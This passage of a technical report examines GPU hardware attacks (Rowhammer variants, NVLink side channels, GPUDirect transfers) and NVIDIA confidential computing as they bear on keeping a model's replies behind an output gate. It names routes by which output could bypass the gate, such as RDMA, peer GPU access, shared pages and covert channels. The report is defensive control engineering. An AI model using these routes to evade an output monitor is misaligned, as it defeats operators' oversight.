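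The driver weakness also affects GPUs on which the researchers found no Rowhammer errors. They simulated the errors on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server GPU, and the second half of the attack worked on both. It also worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Anyone who found another way to take over an NVIDIA GPU could probably have used the same route into the host.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

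Two other teams published similar attacks at about the same time. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and caused errors on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, so the weakness wasn't limited to one faulty card. They found no errors on eight cards of the next generation, which use a different memory type, GDDR6X. Their attack gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the host's main memory. Once they had mapped the card's weak spots, the attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials.

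*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also tampered with the GPU's page tables. It had 2.2 errors per memory bank (a section of a memory chip) to work with on an RTX A6000, compared with about 95 for GDDRHammer.

GDDRHammer reaches all of main memory, which suggests that the IOMMU wasn't restricting the GPU, because a properly configured IOMMU would have limited the GPU to the pages on its list. Hu and colleagues don't mention the IOMMU in the assumptions they list for their attacker, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, confirm that both GDDRHammer and GeForge worked with the IOMMU disabled. They add that Ubuntu, the operating system on Hu's test machine, often leaves it off by default. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) also gives a disabled IOMMU as a condition and describes this as the default in firmware settings.

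GDDRHammer and GeForge therefore show that without an IOMMU, an attacker needs no flaw in the driver, because the GPU can read the API server's memory directly.

### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each small block of data. The kind used in these workstation cards can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, and the hardware then flips a bit that was correct and continues with corrupted data.

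On cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC takes up 6.25% of the capacity, which leaves 45 of the 48 GB on an RTX A6000. It also slows the card by up to 10%. Many owners leave it off for these reasons, and GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA recommends switching ECC on, which was enough to stop GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge because they rarely produced two errors in the same block.

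GPUThor (September 2026) showed that ECC is no longer enough. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues caused up to 23,500 times as many errors per gigabyte as GPUHammer had. With ECC on, they searched four memory banks of an RTX A6000 and found 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one triple-bit error that it missed.

The missed error was enough to repeat GPUBreach and gain administrator rights on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. One such error is a small sample, but the card has 384 banks, so a patient attacker could search many more of them.

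The GPU stops all programs about 10 milliseconds after an error is detected, and in that time an attacker could take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The researchers considered the GPUBreach route difficult to complete that quickly with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU therefore still makes the attack harder, since 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for an attack with the IOMMU off.

| Attack | Error correction | IOMMU | Result on the host |
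|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | Access to all main memory |
| GeForge | Off | Off | Administrator rights |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Administrator rights |
| GPUThor, with a detected error | On | Off | Administrator rights |
| GPUThor, with a missed error | On | On | Administrator rights |

ECC also gives an attacker a way to disrupt the service. Lin and colleagues could crash the card about once an hour. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the server is down for about five and a half hours a day.

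The risk to large AI servers remains uncertain. The researchers caused no errors on any card with HBM that they tested. The A100, a server GPU with HBM, uses the same class of error correction, so a triple error would get past it too. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* repeats a report that the attack can still work on the A100, but the paper supports only the narrower claim about error correction.

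### Closing the path

The IOMMU should be on from the firmware's first instruction. Its tables should start empty, so that no device can reach memory until the firmware or operating system adds an entry. The handover from firmware to operating system should leave no gap in protection. Operators should also turn off pass-through mode and check their operating system's default. These steps stop the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks as demonstrated, and they close the early-boot window in VU#382314.

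Attestation lets another machine check a server's firmware version and its IOMMU and ECC settings before the server receives the key to the model's weights. A server that fails the check doesn't get the key. The check should happen after every restart, because an administrator could have changed the settings since the last one.

ECC is worth its overhead on any GDDR6 card that runs other people's code, even though GPUThor can get past it. With ECC on, an attacker has to search for days for rare errors, and the search produces many corrected errors that an administrator can see. A sudden rise in corrected errors should trigger an alarm early, because Lin and colleagues caution that the counter largely stops after a few thousand. They found no errors on the newer cards they tested, so replacing the card is another option.

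A more lasting remedy has to come from manufacturers. Memory chips can count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page table entry and refuse any entry that doesn't match, which GPUBreach says would stop its attack completely. A simpler change would be for the driver to keep page tables physically away from users' data.

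Drivers should treat everything a device writes as untrusted. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver first copy the data to memory the GPU can't reach, and then check every length and position before using it. Otherwise, a hostile GPU could change a value after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. This would block GPUBreach's step from the GPU to the host, no matter how the attacker took over the GPU. It would not protect the replies in the GPU's own memory.

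Every GPU attack in this section requires the attacker to run code on the GPU, which a customer who only sends prompts can't do. An operator can keep other code off the GPU by reserving the whole server for the model and its gate. If the model works as an agent and writes its own programs, those programs should run on a different machine.

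## Transfers between GPUs: NVLink and GPUDirect

Even a server reserved for one model has several GPUs, often eight, that constantly exchange data. Most of this traffic never enters main memory, where the output gate works, and on many servers it is unencrypted.

### Why GPUs exchange data

Large models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, has 397 billion weights, which take up 397 GB at one byte each. The H100, a common server GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least five H100s.

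A common way to split a model is to give each GPU a part of every layer. With two GPUs, the software cuts the table of weights W into W₁ and W₂, and the input x into x₁ and x₂. Then

W x = W₁ x₁ + W₂ x₂.

Each GPU computes one of the two terms, called a partial result, and the GPUs exchange these to get the sum. This exchange happens twice per layer in typical models. The GPUs may also divide the vocabulary, so that each computes the logits for its share and sends them to the GPU that picks the next token.

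Another method puts several complete layers on each GPU, and each GPU passes the hidden state to the next. An operator can also use one GPU to process the prompt and another to generate the reply, in which case the first sends its KV cache to the second.

The table uses the Llama-3.1-8B sizes from the first section. That model fits on one GPU, but its figures give a rough idea of the amounts.

| What crosses between GPUs | When | Size for 1,000 tokens |
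|---|---|---|
| Partial results | GPUs share each layer | about 520 MB from each GPU |
| Logits | GPUs share the vocabulary | about 256 MB in total |
| Hidden states | Each GPU has its own layers | about 8 MB at each handover |
| KV cache | A request moves to another GPU | about 130 MB |

Much of this data is equivalent to plaintext. The logits are the easiest to use, because an observer needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights. With eight GPUs, the observer would miss about an eighth of the logits, since the GPU that collects them computes its own share locally. Partial results are much harder to use, because each layer only adds to the hidden state and the observer would have to capture all 64 sums for a token to rebuild the final state.

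### NVLink and NVSwitch

NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs and is much faster than PCIe. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways programs use it. A program can copy a block of data from one GPU to another, let one GPU read another's memory in place, or let the driver move data when a GPU needs it.

In the first two generations of NVLink, a packet carries at most 256 bytes of data. The text of a 1,000-token reply would fit into 16 packets, and an 8 KB hidden state would fit into 32.

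Early servers connected each GPU directly to some of the others. Newer ones use NVSwitches, chips that forward traffic between all the GPUs in a group. A typical server with eight Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) has four of these switches. GPUs that can reach each other this way form an NVLink domain.

### How a reply avoids main memory

The 1,000-token reply from the earlier example normally reaches the gate through main memory. GPUDirect, a group of direct transfer methods from NVIDIA, gives the copies in GPU memory two other ways out.

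GPUDirect peer-to-peer lets one GPU read or write another's memory over NVLink or PCIe. A program on one GPU could copy another's KV cache while that GPU is still generating the reply. If the program belongs to someone else, or sends its results somewhere the gate doesn't cover, the gate will check the reply too late to prevent the leak.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA to other machines, and GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read GPU memory directly. The card fetches the data over PCIe and sends it through the network to a second card, which can write it straight into another server's GPU. Neither server's processor handles the data. The card sends it without involving the operating system, so software on the server that filters ordinary network traffic doesn't inspect it. At 400 gigabits per second, a card would need about 2.6 milliseconds to send the 130 MB of KV cache,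 which is probably less time than most classifiers need to judge the reply.

A gate that monitors only main memory would detect neither transfer. But a customer can't start one by sending prompts. Software on the server first has to give the other GPU or the network card access to the relevant memory, so the attacker must control the serving program, the driver or the host. The danger is greater on servers where the operator has already allowed this access to make the model faster, because a compromised worker process may then need no further permission.

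### What NVBleed could infer

Zhang and colleagues asked how much a co-tenant could learn from NVLink without any access to the data on it. They found two sources of leakage:

- *Timing.* When two programs use a link at once, both slow down. The spy program repeatedly copies a single packet and measures how long this takes. Even 4 bytes of somebody else's data could delay it by more than 10%.
- *Performance counters.* These are built-in meters that help programmers find out why a program is slow. Some of them count all the data on a link, including other users' data.

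The researchers tested both on a local server with eight P100 GPUs and on a rented Google server with eight V100s. In the first experiment, the spy had to identify which of 18 programs was running on other GPUs in the same machine. Eight simulated molecules and ten trained neural networks, mostly for images. The researchers recorded each program 50 times, trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

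The results are F1 scores, which reach 100% when every guess is right. With the victim on two GPUs of the Google server, timing and counters together gave 97.78%, and timing alone gave 96.77%. The task became harder when the victim used more GPUs, and with eight the scores fell to 85.40% for timing and counters together and 73.41% for timing alone.

In the second experiment, the victim used Blender, a program for making animated films, to draw one of 50 cartoon characters. The spy scored 91.56% at identifying the character. This is more worrying than recognising programs, because the program was the same each time and only its data differed.

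The researchers then repeated the Blender test across virtual machines. The victim had GPUs 0 and 1, the spy had GPUs 2 and 3, and nobody used the link between the two pairs. The counters on GPU 2 still changed with the victim's traffic, and the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues rented one server with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it themselves, so their result does not show that Google's customers could spy on each other. A real attacker would first have to get onto the same server as the victim. He would probably also have to install an old driver in his own virtual machine, because NVIDIA has offered a way to restrict the counters since 2019.

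In these tests, NVBleed recognised patterns it had been trained on but did not read any content. The researchers did not try it on a language model, but it could probably count the tokens in a reply, since each token causes a burst of traffic. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the bursts are the same size whatever the token is, so an attacker could learn little else. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the text determines which ones. Their traffic might reveal more, but nobody has shown that it reveals the words.

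Zhang and colleagues also built a covert channel between two GPUs, which relies on a cooperating sender. It carried 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% of the bits wrong. At that speed a 4 KB reply takes about half a second, plus some time for correcting errors, while the channel through main memory described in the LeftoverLocals section takes 27 minutes for the same reply.

All of this applies to the first two generations of NVLink. Zhang and colleagues left the third generation and NVSwitch for later work, and the H100 and its successors use even newer generations. The leak may persist there, because two programs that share a link will always compete for it, but an attacker on a current server would first have to confirm this.

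Partial measures against this attack did not work well. With the counters limited to one reading per second, the researchers could still identify the characters with a score above 40%, and without any counters the score stayed above 83%. Encrypting the link wouldn't help much either, because it hides what the GPUs send but not when or how much.

### Hopper: a firewall around each GPU

Reading the content itself requires access to a GPU's memory or to the link. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which first appeared in full on the Hopper generation, protects the memory by blocking outside access to the compute protected region, where the model and its data are held. A PCIe firewall blocks access from the CPU, and an NVLink firewall blocks access from other GPUs.

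The NVLink firewall stops other GPUs from fetching data but does not encrypt anything, so the data a GPU sends over the link needs separate protection. In its introduction to Protected PCIe, NVIDIA puts the links and switches outside the trust boundary in this mode, so the sending GPU has to encrypt the data and the receiving GPU decrypt it. Both use their copy engines (the units that move data) for this, which delays every transfer.

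By August 2025, operators couldn't use this mode for a model on several GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) allow only one Hopper GPU per confidential virtual machine (CVM), and a program that requests peer access gets an error, according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025). The mode is still good protection for a small model, because the customer has to trust the processor, the GPU and their firmware, but not the links or the switches.

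### Protected PCIe: eight GPUs in one virtual machine

For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, in which the server assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to a single CVM. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs remains encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is plaintext. NVIDIA explains in its introduction that the mode changes the security model to treat NVLink as trusted, because encryption would have slowed some workloads.

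The mode does keep other tenants out, since every GPU and switch belongs to the same customer. The customer must trust the switches as well as the GPUs, and attestation covers both. The remaining gap is that an attacker with physical access to the hardware could read the NVLink traffic. Someone replying in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed this, but expected it to be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so a device that can decode its signals is hard to obtain. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and tapping the link might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice.

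These obstacles would stop most people who get into a server room. They protect less well against a state or a well-funded competitor, who could build the device or buy one from someone who has experience with the link. An operator who considers such attackers realistic should not rely on Protected PCIe alone.

### Blackwell: encryption on the link

Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, has hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode that uses this encryption and allows up to eight GPUs in one CVM. But NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, the month the paper came out, still limited Blackwell to one GPU per CVM, so the hardware was on sale before customers could use this protection.

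That has since changed. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the forum, a user reports that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms support for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300 servers.

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. In its own tests with Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0% to 3.6% for long prompts and by 2.0% to 7.5% for short ones. These figures cover the whole confidential mode and don't show how much of the loss comes from NVLink. Still, even a 7.5% loss is a modest sacrifice for closing a path that Protected PCIe leaves open, at least for an operator who is buying new servers anyway.

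Encryption on the link should stop a physical tap from yielding readable data. The GPUs still decrypt the data to work with it, so the customer has to trust them and their firmware. It is less clear whether the customer also has to trust the switches. Some NVSwitches can add up partial results to save time, which they can't do with numbers they can't decrypt. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the NVLink path encrypted but don't explain whether the switches ever handle plaintext, so a customer should ask NVIDIA.

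### Rubin: a whole rack

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends the protected area from one server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and its sixth-generation NVLink has a bandwidth of 3.6 TB per second, according to NVIDIA. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts all traffic between these chips, including over NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system.

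The rack was in full production by August 2026, according to an NVIDIA product page. These are all claims by the manufacturer or reports of them, and outside researchers will need time to test the design. A larger protected area also means more components to trust, because a flaw in one GPU's firmware could expose data from a model running on all 72.

| Protection | NVLink traffic | What is only fenced off | What the customer must trust |
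|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU per CVM | None between GPUs | The GPU's protected memory | Processor, GPU, firmware |
| Protected PCIe on Hopper | Plaintext | The group of GPUs and switches, against other tenants | The same for all eight GPUs, plus switches and physical links |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | The GPUs' protected memory | Processor, GPUs, firmware, possibly switches |
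| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | The GPUs' protected memory | All processors and GPUs in the protected area and their firmware, possibly switches |

### Controlling which devices are connected

Operators can also close many of these paths by deciding which devices may reach each other. This works on older servers too.

Administrators should start by turning off unneeded peer access between GPUs. GPUs that share a model need it, but a GPU that runs the gate's classifier doesn't, because the classifier can get its text from the API server. Peer transfers over PCIe need a separate check, because traffic between two devices on the same PCIe switch may bypass the IOMMU unless the administrator has set the switch to send it through the processor.

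On servers with NVSwitches, the operator can divide the GPUs into partitions that can't exchange data over NVLink. In the default mode of the driver that NVIDIA describes, a GPU has to be reset when it moves between partitions. The reset takes time, but operators with several tenants should keep this default because it reduces the risk that the next tenant finds leftover data.

Partitions may not stop traffic analysis, though. NVBleed worked across a link that nobody was using, so it is safer to give one tenant the whole NVLink domain. Protected PCIe already requires this, and NVIDIA requires it for its confidential containers, where all GPUs on a server must belong to the same virtual machine. The wasted capacity is tolerable for most large models on an eight-GPU server, but the domain on a Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs, and few customers will want all of them.

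Network cards need the strictest rule, which is no access to GPU memory unless the transfer ends at the gate. An operator whose model fits on one server can usually leave GPUDirect RDMA off and lose little. NVIDIA's 2025 operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in the company's confidential modes, so those modes close this path by default.

A model that runs on several servers is harder to accommodate, because its GPUs have to exchange data over the network. The operator can put the servers' network cards on a separate network and make the gate's machine the only link between that network and the outside. RDMA between the model's servers is then acceptable, since anything that leaves that network still has to pass the gate. If the operator also wants to use NVIDIA's confidential mode on Hopper or Blackwell, data sent between servers has to go through main memory on both the sending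 and receiving servers, which is slower.

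## Encrypting the link between processor and GPU: NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

Every token of a reply crosses the PCIe link from the GPU to reach the output gate. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the tokens when they arrive in main memory, and a person with physical access can record them on the link. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts this traffic and blocks the rest of the server from accessing the GPU's memory.

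The mode works only with a CVM. The server assigns the GPU to one CVM, and the processor and GPU then shield that CVM's data from everything else on the machine. This is a strong defence against a malicious administrator, but it doesn't protect the reply from the software inside the CVM, which handles the reply before the gate does.

NVIDIA has published few technical details, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the design independently in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026). They compared NVIDIA's patents with the public parts of its driver's source code, and recorded what passed between the driver and an H100.

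### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

An administrator turns the mode on with a setting that the card stores, and the setting takes effect at the GPU's next reset. The start-up has four parts:

1. *Secure boot.* Permanent code in a small security processor on the GPU checks that processor's firmware. The driver then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the chip. This firmware passes through unprotected memory, where an administrator could change it, so the GPU runs it only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature.
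2. *Key agreement.* The driver inside the CVM and the GSP create a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In simplified form, the driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, while the GPU picks b and sends gᵇ. Both can compute gᵃᵇ, but somebody who has seen only the two messages can't do so in any realistic time. The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret.
3. *Firewall.* The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
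4. *Attestation.* The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, and a program in the CVM checks it.

The 44 keys belong to three kinds of hardware. The GSP has six, for commands, small memory transfers and error reports. SEC2, a processor that NVIDIA designed for the confidential mode, has another six. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has separate keys for the two directions, and separate keys for ordinary programs and for the operating system:

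6 + 6 + 8 × 2 × 2 = 44.

Using separate keys limits the damage if one leaks. A reply should leave the GPU encrypted with one of the eight keys for ordinary programs' outgoing copies.

Attestation starts from a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key. The signed report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component or setting. The program in the CVM follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. If all these checks pass, the user can mark the GPU as ready. In the full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until then, according to NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025.

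A valid report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, unless somebody has forged the report, as in the TEE.fail attack covered later. It doesn't cover the model-serving software. The processor issues a separate report on the CVM, and that report can cover the software the CVM started with.

### The protected region and the firewall

Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. The model's weights, KV cache, hidden states and logits are there as plaintext because the GPU has to calculate with them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory. An attacker would have to open the chip package to tap that memory. NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against this attack, and Gu and colleagues think opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

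Once a computing unit on the GPU has used the protected region, it can't access any memory outside that region. Any attempt causes an error, so a GPU program can't write a reply directly into main memory. Data has to leave through an engine that encrypts it first. This comes close to complete mediation, but the engine only encrypts the data and doesn't check whether anybody has approved it for release.

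The PCIe firewall limits the host's access to the GPU. Normally the host can read and change the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that configure the chip, through a 16 MB range of addresses. Gu and colleagues wrote a program on the host that read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential computing mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
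|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with readable values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The host needs some of these to manage the card, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do. The researchers ask NVIDIA to document them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still change.

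### Following the reply

The GPU and the CVM cannot read each other's protected memory directly, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in main memory. The host can also read this buffer, so the sender encrypts the data before putting it there.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It turns the key K and a message counter, called the initialization vector (IV), into a stream of random-looking bits as long as the message. It then combines the two with XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1:

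ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ stream(K, IV).

The sender also attaches a tag that it computes from the key and the ciphertext. If somebody changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Each side keeps its own count of messages, so the receiver also rejects a message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

The sender must never use the same IV twice with one key. If it did, an observer could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out the keystream and obtain the XOR of the two plaintexts. The sender normally prevents this by replacing the key before the IVs run out. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software couldn't yet do this on Blackwell GPUs or in Protected PCIe mode. In Protected PCIe mode, operators had to restart the CVM to get new keys, and an application that ran out of IVs would crash, which is inconvenient but much better than reusing one.

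For the 1,000-token reply from the first section, the GPU sends about 1,000 small encrypted messages, one per step, each containing a 4-byte token number.

| Stage | Where the reply is | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU computes hidden states, logits and KV cache, and picks a token | Compute protected region | Plaintext, behind the firewall |
| A copy engine sends the token number | PCIe and staging buffer | Ciphertext |
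| The driver decrypts the number | The CVM's private memory | Plaintext for software in the CVM, ciphertext for the host |
| The API server produces the text and the gate checks it | The CVM's private memory | Plaintext for software in the CVM, ciphertext for the host |
| The API server sends an approved reply to the customer | A second staging buffer, network card | Ciphertext, under the customer's own connection key |

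The host never gets plaintext unless the software in the CVM puts it in shared memory. The GPU's confidential computing mode doesn't cover storage, so if the serving software saves the KV cache to disk, the CVM has to encrypt it first.

### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six ways data crosses between the CVM and the GPU. They added recording code to the public parts of NVIDIA's driver and examined the staging buffers from the host, as a malicious administrator could. They tested a server with one H100 assigned to one CVM, using driver versions from the 550 and 570 series.

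| Data path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and status messages | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions readable, and the host can change some of them |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of driver data | Contents encrypted; the duration gives away large transfers |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | Contents encrypted; the host can see when the GPU logs a new fault |
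| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between main and GPU memory | Commands for this work encrypted; the queue that sets up the system is exposed, but its commands are signed |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase memory | Orders signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Weights, prompts, tokens and program code | Not assessed, because the software is closed-source |

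Gu and colleagues found that payload encryption worked wherever they could test it, but that data around the payload leaked. They conclude in their conference slides that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

*Commands.* The researchers used NVIDIA's developer kit to decode 1,588 types of management command. On the host, the commands' contents were unreadable, but the headers showed sequence numbers and message lengths. An attacker could infer the command type of longer messages with high accuracy, and could also change the queue positions so that the GPU skips commands, repeats them or runs them in the wrong order. The researchers didn't turn this into a working attack, and it wouldn't reveal a reply by itself. But GPUBreach succeeded because the driver used values from a shared buffer without checking them, so NVIDIA should take the weakness seriously. The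 researchers recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions as well.

The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that measures the delay can therefore tell large transfers from small ones. The remedy is to make all transfers take the same time or to add random delays.

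These were internal transfers by the driver. A reply takes a different path, but that path probably has a similar leak, because AES-GCM doesn't hide the length of a message, and a host that sees one small message per step can count the steps. For a single conversation, the count gives the length of the reply but not its wording. Counting is harder on a busy server, where one message usually carries tokens for many customers.

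When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory with zeros. The host can't forge these commands, but it can tamper with the signal that the overwrite is finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data, though this data would remain in the same CVM. A reset wipes the GPU's memory and deletes all session keys before the next tenant gets the card.

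Scrubbing doesn't remove a blocked reply while the server is running. vLLM doesn't return its KV-cache blocks to the driver after each request, so nothing triggers scrubbing. The serving software has to overwrite those blocks itself.

A reply leaves the GPU through the CUDA path, so the lack of an independent test matters most here. The researchers replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that recorded every call. They saw CUDA fetch and use the keys for the copy engines, as expected if CUDA encrypts the data. They couldn't follow the data, and they call their description of the path "reasoned speculation".

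*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes these copies as encrypted with AES-GCM, so NVIDIA's account is probably correct. An operator can roughly check this by having the model write a known text and searching the staging buffers for it from the host. This would find a failure to encrypt, but not a subtle mistake in the encryption.

### Protection from the host only

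Nertney and Mandakolathur list three goals for the mode: the host should not be able to read the code and data in the CVM, the host should not be able to alter them, and simple taps on PCIe or memory should not expose them. These goals suit a company that processes medical records on rented GPUs, but none of them limits what the CVM itself may send out, as an output gate is meant to do.

The software in the CVM can get around a gate because the driver has the session keys, the API server has the text, and the CVM usually has a network connection. An attacker who takes over the serving software through a flaw in one of its libraries can send out each token as soon as the driver has decrypted it, without waiting for the gate. The host's administrator would see only encrypted network traffic, much like any customer's. The attestation reports would probably still match, because they cover the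 firmware and the software as it was when the CVM started.

The best place to run the gate is in a separate CVM from the serving software. If they share a CVM, an attacker with administrator rights there can turn the gate off. If the gate runs on the host, the serving software can't tamper with it, but the host receives every reply as plaintext, including those the gate blocks.

Both CVMs still depend on the processor. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's CVM technology and four on flaws in Intel's. Operators therefore have to install processor updates quickly, even if nothing is wrong with the GPU.

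### A gate that owns the only exit

A design that uses the confidential mode and still confines the model would have these parts:

1. The model's CVM contains the GPU, the weights and the serving software. It has no network card, and its only connection leads to the gate.
2. The gate's CVM contains the classifier and a small release program, and it has the only connection to the outside. It sends nothing without a positive verdict.
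3. A key service releases the key to the weights only after it has checked the attestation reports of both CVMs.
4. Output travels to the gate under a key that the host doesn't have.
5. Hardware outside both CVMs blocks every network connection except the gate's.

An operator can build a version of this now. The driver in the model's CVM decrypts the GPU's output, and the serving software encrypts it again for the gate. A compromised serving program could still read every reply, but it could send replies only to the gate.

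In a stronger version, the GPU would encrypt its output directly for the gate, so the serving software would never have the reply in readable form. Current GPUs can't do this. An H100 agrees on keys only with the driver in the CVM that owns it, and that driver passes those keys to the serving software. NVIDIA would have to let the GPU open a second session with the gate and prevent the GPU from copying output anywhere else. The serving software would need changes too, because it reads each token to check whether the reply is finished.

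| Part of the design | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| A CVM with attested GPUs | Yes |
| A second CVM for the gate, with its own attestation | Yes, but the operator has to set it up |
| A service that releases keys only after attestation | Yes |
| Network rules that a separate processor enforces | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| A small, verified release program | The operator has to write and verify it |
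| A GPU that encrypts its output for a second CVM | No |
| A GPU that refuses to send output anywhere else | No |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a packaged way to run programs in CVMs, list support for several Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and for a service that distributes keys.

An operator can enforce the network rules with a data processing unit, a network card that has its own processor. NVIDIA (2026) says its BlueField-4 enforces rules for network and file access in hardware at up to 800 gigabits per second. In a later announcement about AI agents, NVIDIA claims software on the same card can stop a misbehaving agent "in milliseconds". That is too slow to stop a reply from leaving, because 4 KB crosses an 800-gigabit link in less than a microsecond. The card should therefore block all connections except the gate's.

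At start-up, the program that checks the GPU's attestation report contacts NVIDIA's services over the internet, so in a standard installation the model's CVM needs a network connection. The gate should relay these few requests, or the operator should fetch the reference values in advance.

The classifier may also need its own GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 software added support for several CVMs on one server, each with one GPU, so a small model and its gate can run on the same server. Protected PCIe leaves no GPU free for a second CVM, so the gate of a large model on Hopper has to run on the processor or on another server.

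The design has one weakness that better engineering of the gate can't remove, because a CVM has to share some of its memory with the host to use any device. Sato, Uranami and colleagues explain in *Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX* that a CVM on an AMD processor can make one of its own pages readable without involving the host's software. On an Intel processor the host's software has to take part, but that doesn't stop an attacker who controls that software. A compromised serving program could therefore write a reply into a shared page for an accomplice on the host to collect.

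The operator therefore has to assume that nobody controls both the serving software and the host. This is still an improvement over an ordinary server, where control of either one is enough. The assumption is reasonable if different staff manage the two and neither group can change the other's software, but much weaker if one administrator installs everything.

### Trusted device I/O

The CVM needs staging buffers because it doesn't trust any device. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the IOMMU blocks devices from accessing a CVM's private pages. Without that check, the host could use a network card or GPU to read them.

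Trusted device I/O lets a CVM accept a particular device into its protected area. It relies on two standards:

- *TDISP* sets out how the CVM checks a device's identity and firmware, accepts the device and later releases it.
- *IDE* encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link in hardware and detects changes to it.

After the CVM accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly, so the driver no longer has to encrypt anything or copy it through a staging buffer. This should be faster. It should also remove many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because programmers currently have to protect each kind of data separately and can miss one, whereas the link hardware would protect commands and signals along with the data. Someone tapping the link could still see when data crosses it, and probably how much.

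Direct access requires the CVM to trust the GPU more. A staging buffer limits what a hostile GPU can read in main memory, whereas an accepted GPU could read any private page that the CVM has opened to it. After GPUBreach, this is a serious concern. The CVM should open only the pages that a transfer needs, and the driver should keep checking what the GPU writes to them. *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for CVMs, gives the same warning about direct device access in general.

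Trusted device I/O also does nothing to confine the model. The reply would arrive in the CVM as plaintext, only faster.

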